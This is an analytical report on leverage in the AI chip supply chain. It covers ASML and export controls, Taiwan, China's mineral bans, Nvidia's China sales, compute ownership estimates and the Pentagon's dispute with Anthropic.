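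Dylan's interviews with senior former Dutch and US officials supported the view that the Dutch government wouldn't have acted when it did without American pressure. One former US official called the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) a "pistol on the table" throughout the talks. Several interviewees regretted not having pushed harder.

The former US officials mostly cited alliances, which the Biden administration had come to office promising to repair, to explain why the US government had held back the FDPR. Some officials also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of them mentioned a fear of Dutch retaliation, which is surprising if ASML gave the Dutch government leverage.

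A Dutch threat to withhold EUV machines would have been hard to believe, because the US government could have responded by withholding the light sources that Cymer makes in San Diego. ASML would then have had no EUV machines to sell to anyone. The damage would have spread well beyond ASML, which spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. The US government could also have retaliated in finance or defence.

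The study concludes that a chokepoint gives a middle-sized power leverage only when three conditions hold. A leading power must be unable to replace the asset easily. Losing access must harm the leading power more than withholding it harms the middle-sized power. And the middle-sized power must be able to survive the leading power's response, at least for long enough to matter. ASML clearly meets the first condition, but the Netherlands fails the other two.

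These interviews are limited evidence because they cover a single negotiation, and because former officials may prefer to remember their restraint as loyalty to allies. If the officials never seriously considered forcing the Dutch to comply, they had little reason to think about Dutch retaliation. Their silence about retaliation is good evidence that the Dutch government didn't deter the United States in those years, but weaker evidence that a Dutch government willing to accept large losses couldn't have done so.

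Other writers still see ASML as a powerful lever. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the US government doesn't control the most important lever in its technology contest with China. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* says that US chip rules can't work without ASML. Both are right that the United States needed its controls to cover ASML's machines. But the FDPR let it cover them without Dutch consent, as long as ASML needed American technology more than it needed Chinese customers.

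guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, adds a problem that would remain even if a threat worked. A government that uses its best company as a weapon may discourage founders from building the next one there.

### The new American demands

The Dutch government faces a much wider demand in 2026. Its rules still let ASML sell some immersion machines to parts of the Chinese market and service those already there, according to *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). The MATCH Act, a US bill, would cover every immersion machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law, which would leave officials less room to make exceptions.

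Servicing matters more than new sales in the short run. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a complete servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

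Dutch ministers have mostly responded by lobbying. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to raise his concerns with members of Congress and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* reports that around the time of another such visit, Lutnick told ASML's executives that one of their EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it could account for every machine through remote monitoring.

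By late November Sjoerdsma had the support of the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, who said allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on each other. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*, a Romanian article based on Reuters reporting, says Sjoerdsma had also discussed a joint European response with other ministers. They agreed it would be important but didn't describe it publicly. The EU could withstand American retaliation much better than the Netherlands alone, so a joint threat would at least be easier to believe.

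In early December, congressional leaders cleared the MATCH Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, they made one change that would help toolmakers by letting ASML apply for American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban.

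The change isn't clear evidence of Dutch influence, because American and Japanese toolmakers also benefit. It also may not be worth much. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier Senate version that also used licences for servicing but required officials to refuse them for the named Chinese factories.

### Taiwan's shield and its price

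TSMC's importance may help protect Taiwan from a Chinese attack, an idea the journalist Craig Addison called the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. An attack would probably stop Taiwan's chip factories, which need a constant supply of foreign parts and expertise. China would lose chips that its own industries use, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island.

This argument faces serious objections. China's leaders claim Taiwan as Chinese territory and may accept a very large economic loss to gain control of it. US export controls probably weaken the shield, because Chinese companies can't legally buy the best AI chips made in Taiwan's factories and so have less to lose if those factories are destroyed. Each advanced factory TSMC builds in the United States also gives Americans slightly less reason to fight for the ones in Taiwan. The argument is hard to test, because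 China's leaders have many other reasons not to start a war.

The shield hasn't prevented American economic pressure. Taiwan signed an investment memorandum and a trade agreement with the United States in early 2026, and it expects to keep a general tariff rate of 15 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States. In return, Taiwan has secured terms for separate chip tariffs that the US government hasn't announced yet. Chips within a quota would enter duty-free, and others would face a tariff of at most 15 percent, according to UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*.

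A company's tariff-free quota can be 2.5 times the capacity it builds in the United States, as Taiwan's economy minister explains in UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*. A company that builds an American plant for 100,000 wafers a year could import another 250,000 under the quota, so it could still make in Taiwan about 71 percent of its chips for American customers. Taiwan has given up a lot, but these terms don't require it to give up most of its production.

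The threat of American chip tariffs has affected Taiwan even though it has not been carried out. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in June that the later the tariffs came, the better, because Taiwan wanted to settle its quota and exemptions first, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). Taiwan is also preparing to criminalize shipping restricted AI hardware to China. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, linked the planned controls directly to commitments in the trade agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Taiwan has its own security reasons for these controls, but Kung's statement is fairly direct evidence that American pressure changed its government's policy.

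TSMC's reasons for building so much in Arizona are harder to determine. In 2020, the company planned to spend $12 billion there. It had raised that to $65 billion before Donald Trump returned to office, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion. Trump claimed in December that the total had reached $365 billion, which TSMC denied, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*.

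Trump's tariff threat probably affected where TSMC expanded more than whether it did. Trump credits his tariffs for TSMC's pledge, and about three quarters of it dates from his second term. But the Biden administration had already offered the company up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. TSMC attributes the latest increase to demand from its main American customers, and demand for AI chips would have given it a reason to expand even without tariffs.

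TSMC's Arizona factories remain behind those in Taiwan. The first began volume production in late 2024, using a 4-nanometre process, and is now contributing to profits. The second should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, nearly two years after TSMC began mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. TSMC plans to start moving equipment into the third factory in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

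Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced TSMC's foreign plants can be. Such limits would protect its "silicon shield", but the gap between Taiwan and the foreign plants could persist even without them because new factories take so long to build. In October 2026, TSMC had 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in progress in Taiwan and five or six plants of all kinds abroad. For some years, an attack on Taiwan would still cut off most of the world's supply of the best chips.

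Taiwan's position resembles the Dutch one. It could do enormous damage by withholding chips from the United States, but it relies on the United States to help defend it. Its control over chip supply may therefore deter an attack but give it little power to refuse American demands.

### China's minerals

Gallium and rare earths are a tiny business compared with advanced chips. Yet the Chinese government has used them to bargain with the United States more effectively than the Dutch government has used ASML.

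China had required export licences for gallium since 2023, and in December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Many people saw the ban as retaliation for new US controls on chip technology. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars and missiles. China makes 94 percent of these magnets, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026).

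In October 2025 the Chinese government announced licence requirements for five more rare earths and extended its controls to goods that foreign companies make with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) observes that controlling foreign-made goods in this way is much the same idea as the FDPR.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea later that month and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October measures for a year, and soon afterwards it also suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States. The US government suspended a new rule that had extended its export controls to affiliates of Chinese companies it had already restricted, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Governments usually defend export controls as a matter of security,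 so suspending one in a trade deal was a significant concession.

It is unclear how much the minerals contributed to this concession. Both governments had imposed tariffs and both wanted relief, so the United States might have offered something anyway. China also gave up little in return, since it had only just announced the measures it withdrew. But the Dutch government, with a far more profitable chokepoint, got no comparable concession from the United States after 2022.

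China meets the conditions that the Netherlands did not. A gallium ban costs it almost nothing directly but could stop production at an American manufacturer. China's economy is also large enough to withstand American retaliation for a long time. A complete break in trade would still hurt both countries, China more than the United States, which helps explain why neither government has gone that far.

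The truce has lasted into December 2026, but only through short extensions. On 9 November China extended its suspension of the October 2025 measures until 10 January 2027. It later extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need licences for these minerals and can't sell them to the US military.

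The remaining licence requirements are useful to the Chinese government even when it approves applications. Officials examine rare-earth exports case by case, so they can probably learn who uses which material and who would suffer most from a delay. They can also tighten controls again without passing new rules.

China's minerals have evidently given it something to trade in negotiations, but they haven't stopped the United States from adding new restrictions. In November the US Commerce Department began restricting Chinese companies' access to large clusters of advanced chips in other countries. China threatened countermeasures but still extended the suspension of its minerals ban. The US government then proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

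### How buyers escape

Buyers start looking for alternatives once they take a threat seriously, and they may not return when it passes. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* describes research showing that American companies exposed to the US tariffs of 2018 and 2019 became 82 percent more likely to end a relationship with a Chinese supplier. Finding a new one elsewhere in Asia took them three years on average. After such a long search, a company has good reason to keep its new supplier, even a more expensive one.

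Minerals take longer because they require new refineries. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker considers that overly optimistic and reports that China is expected to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030. China's leverage should therefore last several more years, although each new round of controls makes it easier for rival producers to find investors.

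American leverage can also weaken. A European machine that used no American technology would fall outside the foreign direct product rule. Replacing Cymer's light source or American design software would take a very long time, so the US is unlikely to lose this leverage over ASML soon, but simpler tools may be easier to redesign without American technology.

China has gone furthest in replacing foreign suppliers because the United States has restricted it most. Domestic companies supplied less than a tenth of the chipmaking tools sold in China in 2021 and more than a quarter in 2026, according to estimates by the broker Bernstein reported in Hindustan Times. These figures cover all chipmaking tools, many of them much simpler than lithography machines, so they don't measure how close China is to replacing ASML.

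Chinese factories have also bought as much foreign equipment as they could. They spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. By one estimate they now have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make AI processors, including Huawei's Ascend 950. David Dai of Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

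Supporters and opponents of the MATCH Act disagree mainly about what China would do without it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, believes China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, selling China more machines would bring ASML a few years of revenue but help a future competitor. Dassen argues that the restrictions themselves would speed up China's work on competing technology. ASML also uses its Chinese revenue to pay for research that keeps it ahead.

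Recent history doesn't settle this disagreement. China's toolmakers gained market share while the controls were tightening, but the Chinese government was also subsidising them heavily at the time. Both sides could be partly right. China probably wants to replace ASML whatever the United States does, and a ban would give Chinese factories a stronger reason to accept worse domestic machines while those machines improve.

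Ending ASML's service work could also help Chinese competitors directly. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times expects the abandoned machines to end up with Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. That would give it some of the practical knowledge that has protected ASML for decades.

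According to the think tank ORF Middle East, Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had developed a prototype EUV machine. The machine isn't commercially viable yet. ASML started investing in EUV in the 1990s, and chipmakers didn't use it for mass production until around 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time because they already know the method works, but they still have to match ASML's suppliers, such as Zeiss. Even a slow, unreliable machine could weaken the controls, because it would help Chinese factories that can't buy an EUV machine.

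## Who decides where AI chips go

TSMC can't make all the advanced chips its customers want, so some customers have to wait. In 2026 the main AI accelerators moved to its N3 process, which until then had mostly supplied phones and computers. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, call TSMC a "kingmaker" among the customers competing for this capacity and report that it clearly favoured AI over consumer electronics. They estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones that year could instead yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors or about 1.5 million of Google's TPU accelerators. A company that gets those wafers still needs several other companies, and usually a government, to agree before it can train a model.

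### From the wafer to the training run

| Step | Who can refuse | What a refused buyer can try |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processor | TSMC | Waiting, or redesigning the chip for Samsung or Intel |
| Supplying high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Offering a higher price |
| Selling the accelerator | Nvidia or another designer | A rival accelerator, often with rewritten software |
| Exporting it | The US government, and sometimes the importing one | Lobbying, renting abroad or smuggling |
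| Renting out the compute | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies | Another cloud company |
| Providing a site and power | Local authorities and electricity suppliers | Another location |

A refusal by TSMC is among the hardest to get around. TSMC has run out of the dust-free factory space that chipmaking needs, and Chiam and colleagues expected in March 2026 that its supply would fall short of demand for another two years. Tesla has arranged for both Samsung and TSMC to make its next chips, but few companies have done the same for their best accelerators.

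Memory makers have also become freer to refuse orders for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. HBM's higher margins used to make up for this, but ordinary memory has become so expensive that a manufacturer now gives up little by declining to make more HBM. Packaging is easier to get from other suppliers. Nvidia, for example, hired the American company Amkor to package some of its processors for China.

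Nvidia could damage OpenAI much more than Anthropic by withholding chips. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia's chips, while Amazon's Trainium accelerators probably made up about half of Anthropic's supply at the end of 2025, measured by power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

A local authority or electricity supplier has little leverage over a cloud company that is still choosing a site, because other places want the investment, but it has more once the data center is built. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had computing power equivalent to about 470,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly two fifths of all the computing power Anthropic used. Anthropic would have found it very hard to work around a long dispute over the site's electricity supply.

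### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic owned hardly any and rented nearly all of what they used.

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by dividing chip sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents based on how many calculations it can do per second. It then repeats the estimate with many plausible inputs and reports the middle result with a range around it. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips.

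Estimating use is harder, because a cloud company's chips serve many customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
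| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Some of these estimates are better supported than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI worked out how many chips that would run. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same answer. The Anthropic figure depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI described Anthropic's capacity to investors. Epoch AI had to judge how much of their capacity Google and Meta keep for advertising and other uses, which is why DeepMind's range is so wide.

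The middle estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. By then chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, but not all of them were running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in use and the five developers had 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were in use and they had 51 percent. Epoch AI's conclusion that these developers used less than half of the world's compute is therefore probably right, but it depends on how quickly data centres install their chips.

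Much of the rest ranks advertisements and social media posts. Smaller developers, open-weight models, video generators and scientific models also use some of it.

The leading developers' share could grow quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world's total triples. After $t$ years their share is

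$$0.2 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent in five. Until then they can grow by outbidding other users for chips. After that they can only grow as fast as the suppliers do, and keeping up a fourfold pace would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion annually. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy.

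Developers would then depend more on TSMC and the memory makers, because there would be few other users left to outbid for chips. The suppliers would depend on the developers too, because a company that sells most of its output to two customers can't easily do without either. A government that wanted to limit frontier training would also have fewer companies to watch.

### Why suppliers ration instead of raising prices

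TSMC and Nvidia earn very high margins but still have queues of customers. In a simple market, they would raise prices until the queues disappeared. TSMC's executives have repeatedly described their pricing as strategic rather than opportunistic. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready.

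One explanation is that lower prices help the market grow by leaving customers with money for more data centres. They also give customers less reason to design their own chips, which fits Nvidia's position because several of its largest customers could become competitors. But lower prices can't have been a very effective deterrent, since Google and Amazon have both developed accelerators.

Customer relations probably explain more of TSMC's behaviour. A company starts designing a chip for a particular TSMC process years before selling it, and would hesitate to do so if it expected TSMC to raise the price once it was too late to switch. Memory makers let their prices soar during the same AI boom, but their customers don't need to trust them in the same way, because one manufacturer's ordinary memory can usually replace another's. Memory prices have always swung sharply, however, so the comparison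 is only suggestive.

Some of the restraint may be because buyers and makers of HBM agree on prices in advance. Chiam and colleagues expected the shortage to show up more clearly in the negotiations for 2027.

Fear of antitrust action is a weaker explanation for low prices, at least in the United States. American law generally lets a monopolist charge high prices, but it can punish one that cuts off customers for buying from a rival. Nvidia therefore has a stronger legal reason to allocate chips fairly than to charge less for them. European law can treat an excessive price as an abuse in itself, though such cases are rare.

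Whatever Nvidia's reason for rationing accelerators, doing so preserves leverage over customers that it would lose by raising the price. Suppose a cloud company would pay up to $50,000 for an accelerator that Nvidia sells for $40,000. Losing its place in the queue for 100,000 accelerators would deprive the company of $1 billion in value beyond the purchase price. Nvidia gives up that $1 billion in revenue by not charging the higher price, but the company has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

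There is little sign that either company has used this influence to change how developers build or release their models. Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC's priorities as commercial. AI processors are larger and sell for more than phone chips, and they have produced most of TSMC's recent growth.

### Nvidia's sales to China

*Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. Nvidia has spent years trying to sell more chips in China and has not succeeded, so profit alone does not decide where chips go.

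The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed weaker ones, such as the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the US government blocked those too. In July it promised to license the H20 again, according to an article republished by SoylentNews, but then the Chinese government stopped the country's largest technology companies from buying chips Nvidia had made for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the company's revenue from AI chips in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

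Huang then lobbied for permission to sell the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Trump agreed in December 2025, and the US government wanted 25 percent this time. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia must bring them to the United States for testing and pay the tariff before they can go to China.

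The January 2026 rule also gave the government a say in how Nvidia allocates chips among its customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports couldn't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China couldn't exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States.

Nvidia won another victory at about the same time, when Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. According to Eastland, the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million (about ten minutes of profit at its current rate) and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

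Something other than money may have persuaded Trump. He had recently met Xi Jinping, and under their truce the United States was to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Huang's request therefore also suited Trump's China policy. Nvidia's request to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips failed.

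Sales of US AI chips to China depend on the Chinese government as well as the US government. Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted more than 200,000 Nvidia H200s, according to Patria.cz's *Největší trh světa pootevírá dveře*, a Czech article based on Bloomberg's reporting. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Chinese companies had held back after guidance from their own government.

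Chinese officials had reason to refuse the chips because they wanted to build up domestic chipmakers. They also worried that someone might tamper with the chips during the stop in the United States that allowed the US government to collect its share.

In August, Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200 chips but could use them only in Hong Kong, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). By November, about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

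Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but didn't explain why. Those chips had brought in $2.4 billion that quarter, about 2 percent of the company's revenue. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Nvidia's board said it didn't intend to bring Huang back, but reversed itself within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him. Neither man had a vote at Nvidia, so this is a clear case of state influence without control rights, although it benefited Huang, who had lobbied Trump for two years.

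The scandal hurt Nvidia in Congress. In December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the MATCH Act for the defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. An earlier draft described by Lau and colleagues would have made such a ban permanent. Nvidia can still legally sell the H200 to China with a licence, but it isn't shipping the chip, and China has been letting very few in.

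Nvidia helped change American policy in 2025, which few companies could have done. But the American and Chinese governments still prevented most of the chip sales that Nvidia and large Chinese companies wanted.

This was an easy test for the governments, though, because Nvidia had other customers waiting. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said new US limits on renting chips to Chinese companies wouldn't reduce its revenue because it had a backlog of orders elsewhere. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Kress is right, Nvidia has little reason to fight hard until supply catches up with demand.

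### What the Gulf states bought

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can offer American companies capital and energy, but they still need US licences for advanced AI chips.

During Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, more than two and a half times OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI is a partner in the first gigawatt. According to the White House, the UAE promised in return to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and to bring its security rules closer to America's. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

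Chip deliveries lagged far behind the announcements. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, provided they met security and reporting requirements. By Epoch AI's conversion, each company's maximum is equivalent to roughly 90,000 H100s, or about 5 percent of what OpenAI was using at the time.

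Money and energy got the Gulf states access to American AI chips and a role as hosts for data centres, but not freedom to use the chips as they like. The US government can refuse the next export licence if it dislikes what happened to the last shipment. The Gulf states' alternative is Huawei, and American officials who favoured the chip deals argued that refusing them would push the Gulf states towards it. But Huawei is a limited alternative while it struggles to make enough chips for China.

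Abu Dhabi's leverage over American AI developers may grow as its data center campus expands. If a developer comes to rely on Abu Dhabi for much of its compute, a dispute there over electricity or permits could badly hurt that company.

### Compute as a means of governing AI

A government that wants to influence frontier AI could try to control data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the most practical of these. A large data centre needs thousands of chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Officials can count chips and calculate what they can do. They can also withhold chips, which is nearly impossible with an algorithm that anyone can copy. Because few companies make advanced chips, a government needs the cooperation of only a handful.

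Governments could learn who can train large models, for example through a register of advanced chips. They could change who gets compute by subsidising researchers or restricting particular buyers. They could also enforce rules through the hardware itself, perhaps with chips that can't join an unauthorised large cluster.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that such powers could invade privacy and concentrate control in a few hands. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing any thresholds regularly. A specialised biology model, for example, may be dangerous even if it needs relatively little compute.

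A government that could require companies to report their chips to a register would know much more than outside researchers do. Epoch AI's researchers study compute full time, yet the high end of their range for DeepMind is two and a half times the low end.

### Ways around the controls

Chinese companies could apparently rent the advanced chips they were unable to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips because data centres there could serve Chinese customers remotely. American rules banned exports "for an entity" based in China but didn't clearly cover renting.

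In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued a rule to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips installed years ago if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

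BIS's legal authority is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and it supported a bill that would have given it power over such services. The AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions on remote access, might settle the question. There was also disagreement within the government. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

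Smuggling is harder to measure. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It restricted exports to Megaspeed only on 23 November, after the scandal broke.

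The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders cleared for inclusion in the same defence bill, would require exported chips to carry a tracking mechanism. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Congress changed Nvidia's behaviour before passing anything. Just before Huang's Senate hearing, the company announced that many of its overseas cloud customers would have to install software that can locate its processors.

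Better algorithms also weaken the controls, by reducing the number of chips a model needs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 12,500 in two years. A fixed limit on chips therefore delays a capability more than it prevents it. But the leading developers can use the same improvements to build more capable models, so a country with fewer chips may remain behind even as it matches their earlier ones.

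Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips give AI developers an alternative to Nvidia, which weakens Nvidia's leverage over them. But developers who switch still depend on TSMC, which makes the latest versions of both chips, and are still subject to the same US export controls, which the Commerce Department administers.

Huawei's Ascend chips could weaken both Nvidia and American controls, because the company designs them in China and SMIC can make them there. Nvidia once had 95 percent of China's market for advanced AI chips, and Huang says its share has fallen to zero. He argues that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve. But China's own import limits also protect Huawei, so lifting the American restrictions wouldn't necessarily bring Nvidia's customers back. The Chinese developer Zhipu has opened a one-gigawatt data centre with no Nvidia chips, according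 to BGR. Nobody outside the company seems to know which Chinese chips it uses or how well they perform.

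## What governments can impose on AI developers

When the American and Chinese governments blocked some of Nvidia's sales, the company had other customers waiting. An AI developer has fewer ways to avoid pressure from its own government, which can buy from it, own part of it and regulate it.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the department asked for the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department got much of what it wanted through ordinary bargaining.

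The two remaining restrictions existed only as contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and the department's affiliates. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that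 it is essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to replace them. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told all companies that do business with the military to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

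### What the designation put at risk

Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. All its government contracts together bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. A government that can only end its own contracts has little leverage over a company that depends on them so little.

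Hegseth's order was a much larger threat because it reached Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the department by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the contract's maximum value.

Some customers reacted within days. AllMind AI's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, a machine-written summary of press coverage, mentions a paused $15 million deal and two financial firms that wouldn't sign contracts worth $80 million without a right to cancel. Anthropic also lowered its estimate of annual recurring public-sector revenue from over $500 million to about $350 million.

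These estimates all come from Anthropic, which had good reason both to give the court a large number and to reassure its customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of the department's contracts and left the vast majority of them unaffected. The estimates and the reassurance can both be true, because a worried customer may leave even if the law lets it stay. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the dispute.

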